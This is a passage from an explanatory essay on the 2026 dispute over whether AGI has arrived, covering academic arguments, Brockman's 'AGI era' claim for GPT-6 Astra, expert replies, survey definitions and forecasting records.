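They argue that leading models meet the first two levels. They think it unfair to demand the third of a machine, because few people would meet it. An experiment by other researchers at the same university supports the claim about the first level. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

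This is a performance definition. One objection to it is that language models learn inefficiently, because they need enormous amounts of text while children learn concepts from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who got there in a year.

The reply is correct about how well the two masters play, but someone choosing a person to train in an unfamiliar game would want to know about those ten years. The slow master is evidence that slow learners can succeed, but he isn't evidence about a system with frozen weights, which might never master the game. Chen and colleagues have a better point when they complain that people in the industry demand "instant learning" from machines, since nobody expects a graduate to become a tax adviser instantly either.

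Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute both the definition and the facts in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening that definition. The history only partly supports them. Goertzel's book required an ability to learn, but Gubrud's earlier definition was mainly about replacing people at work.

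Their factual case is that good test results don't last when conditions change. They cite medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing, a sign that the models weren't using it, but became unstable after small changes to the cases. In another experiment, people and language models often agreed in their final ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This would be a serious weakness in a tax adviser, who has to recognise when the law is unclear.

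Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, and firms can be slow to profit from a capable system, just as they can be slow to make good use of a capable new employee. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to defining AGI in economic terms, so they can't easily treat slow economic change as proof that AGI is absent.

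Most of the disagreement is therefore about the definition, but experiments can check the claim that models fail under small changes. Both sides wrote before Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3. That result is evidence against a general inability to handle new situations, but it doesn't show whether the newest models still give confident answers when they have little evidence.

### Objections from philosophers

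Philosophers raised further objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any typed test, but only the people who filled in the table would be intelligent.

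Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. Maudlin answers that we also know how people came to behave as they do. A shopper can safely judge at a glance that an apple is real, unless she knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. He thinks a good answer is likewise weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine that engineers built to give good answers.

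The background also matters for the graduate question, but for a more practical reason. Good work is weak evidence of learning if developers trained the machine on that work. Whether a machine that did learn a new tax code would be intelligent is a separate question, which might not matter to a client.

Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI seems to shift during their argument. They start by requiring that it do almost all the tasks a human can do. When critics object that models have no bodies, they answer that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent. Story replied that such an alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition of AGI, because humans do some cognitive tasks with their bodies. The shift makes no difference for tax advice, but it matters for surgery, which requires movement.

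Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Two people could agree on the definition of AGI and on every test result, and still disagree about whether a machine that meets the definition has a mind.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

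OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after announcing the end of the payments tied to AGI. Brockman ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials contained no formal claim that it had reached AGI.

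It isn't clear which definition Brockman had in mind. The charter's definition still stands, but OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, the definition given in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, in the Swiss newspaper Blick, describes his argument as practical: the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, through the software that people use.

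Journalists had to supply a definition themselves. Blick used the charter's, while Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* defined AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans. Readers of the two articles could therefore have understood Brockman's claim differently.

Under the charter's definition, evidence about paid work should matter most. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, an article in the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, but acknowledges that a missing score doesn't disprove the claim. OpenAI did publish scores on other tests of work, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. None of these scores alone shows that Astra outperforms people at *most* valuable work.

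In one demonstration, similar to the running example of the tax adviser, OpenAI had Astra draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report an employee's wages. Millions of people file such returns, and Astra's training material almost certainly covered the rules, so the demonstration has almost no bearing on whether it could learn a new tax code.

### Replies to Brockman

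Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes replies from two Australian specialists. One of them, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

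This prediction is testable, but it depends on a demanding definition that Brockman didn't adopt. Astra might fail at something an eight-year-old does easily and still be able to learn tax law, much as a colour-blind graduate can. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test of AGI, because the word "general" covers so much.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's definition contains a value judgement. If a country paid carers more, an unchanged machine could fall further short of AGI. She also asks which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at what tasks, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to support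 the claim. Her reasoning supports calling the claim undecidable for now rather than false.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to agree with part of this. Shortly before the launch, he described AGI on a podcast as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". According to Tech Trenches, he had already told the broadcaster CNBC in August 2025 that the term wasn't very useful. Siegler concludes, cynically, that if AGI is a marketing term, OpenAI loses nothing by using it for marketing. Brockman may well be sincere, but his claim included nothing outsiders could check.

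### Other dates for the arrival of AGI

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. The reports of his September post give no definition of AGI, so it is unclear whether he had changed his standard or was repeating his earlier view. Nvidia sells the processors OpenAI trains its models on, and would benefit if customers believed him.

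Others date AGI several years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. He thinks a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of abilities, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

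Few dispute that the models of 2023 could attempt a huge variety of tasks and did many of them badly. Agüera y Arcas calls that general intelligence, but it would not qualify under most definitions in use today. Meeting his definition also would not show that an AI can teach itself a specialist field, because a system can attempt legal, medical and accounting work without being able to become good at any of them.

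Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a much higher standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. This is a learning definition, but the graduate herself would not meet it. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and lacks a creative spark. That it does nothing he couldn't do counts against it less than it may seem to, because Goertzel is an expert. A system that could do everything he can, only faster, would be well above the graduate baseline.

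### How survey questions define AGI

Surveys replace one person's declaration with the views of many, but the organisers still have to choose a definition. That choice had an especially clear effect in a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, long before the models in this dispute existed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) describe asking 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals when machines would overtake human workers, with the question worded in two ways.

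Some researchers predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others predicted when people could build machines to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50% date was 2116.

The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to take over every occupation fairly soon afterwards. Perhaps the researchers took "occupation" to include trust, responsibility and dealing with clients, which a list of tasks leaves out. Quoting only one of the dates would misrepresent what they expected.

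The forecasting website Metaculus avoids vague wording by listing exact conditions. It has two well-known questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and one for the first general system:

| Question | What has to happen | Does the system have to learn something new? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not explicitly |
| AI Impacts, occupations | People could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply | No, since each occupation could have its own machine |
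| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a test of common-sense language and the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explores a video game | Yes, the video game, within 100 hours of play |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a longer and harder Turing test, a wide-ranging knowledge test and a programming test, and assembles a model car | Only in following the instructions for the car |

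Exact conditions make it easier to agree on whether an event has happened, but they can let a minor requirement determine the date. A system might do the work of every office profession and still not resolve the stronger question because it had no robot able to build the car. The weaker question also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Data covering most of the web probably contains more than that, so the condition could disqualify a model trained on it, however good its mathematics is.

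None of the four questions covers whether a system can learn a specialist field it wasn't trained in. The video game test comes closest, because it limits the amount of practice. The knowledge test in the stronger Metaculus question includes professional law, medicine and accounting, but a model can pass it using what it learned in training. The AI Impacts question about tasks covers learning only if "every task" includes learning a new job, and the respondents may not have read it that way.

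### How accurate expert forecasts have been

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. More recently, experts have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

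One surprise doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. But expert opinion also changes quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2060, and about a year later that date had moved to 2047. If one year of progress can move the date by 13 years, it is better evidence of how researchers felt at the time than of when machines will be able to do every task.

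Kahneman and Klein's requirement of rapid feedback helps to explain this. Someone who forecasts next month's benchmark scores gets some rapid feedback. Nobody has seen a forecast of the date of AGI confirmed, and without an agreed definition, two forecasters who gave different dates could each claim to have been right. Building AI models gives researchers knowledge that outsiders lack, such as what went into the training data, but it doesn't remove the problem.

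Experts are therefore more useful for reporting on specific evidence than for voting on whether a model "is AGI". A tax specialist can judge whether a model's advice on a new tax code is competent, and an engineer can report that the model never saw the code in training. A poll of 2,000 researchers would add little to those two statements.

### Whether to drop the term

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that companies and governments shouldn't treat AGI as a moment they can watch for. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was a clear event with obvious consequences. AI is unlikely to transform the economy suddenly at any level of ability, because organisations need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. A declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments very little guidance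 on what to do next.

The events of 2026 support them. OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the terms that set their payments, so Brockman's later announcement of the "AGI era" had no contractual effect. Huang's two announcements, in March and September, also suggest that "AGI" is a poor way to mark a date.

Their argument gives less reason to give up the idea behind the word, since many useful concepts have no sharp boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't, even though any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Employers likewise distinguish trainees who can learn the job from those who can't, without knowing exactly when competence begins.

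There is also a case for keeping the term as a way to hold companies to their stated aims. OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If AGI becomes a "spiritual concept", outsiders can no longer tell when that commitment applies. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the move from the charter's definition to Brockman's personal judgement, since people could check the old definition even if they disputed it.

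Both sides can have most of what they want if "AGI" is always defined where it is used. Without a definition, Brockman can say that Astra is AGI and Rebecca Johnson can deny it without either of them being wrong about a single fact. If they disagreed instead about whether Astra can learn a new tax code to a professional standard from the materials a trainee would get, a test would show which of them was wrong.
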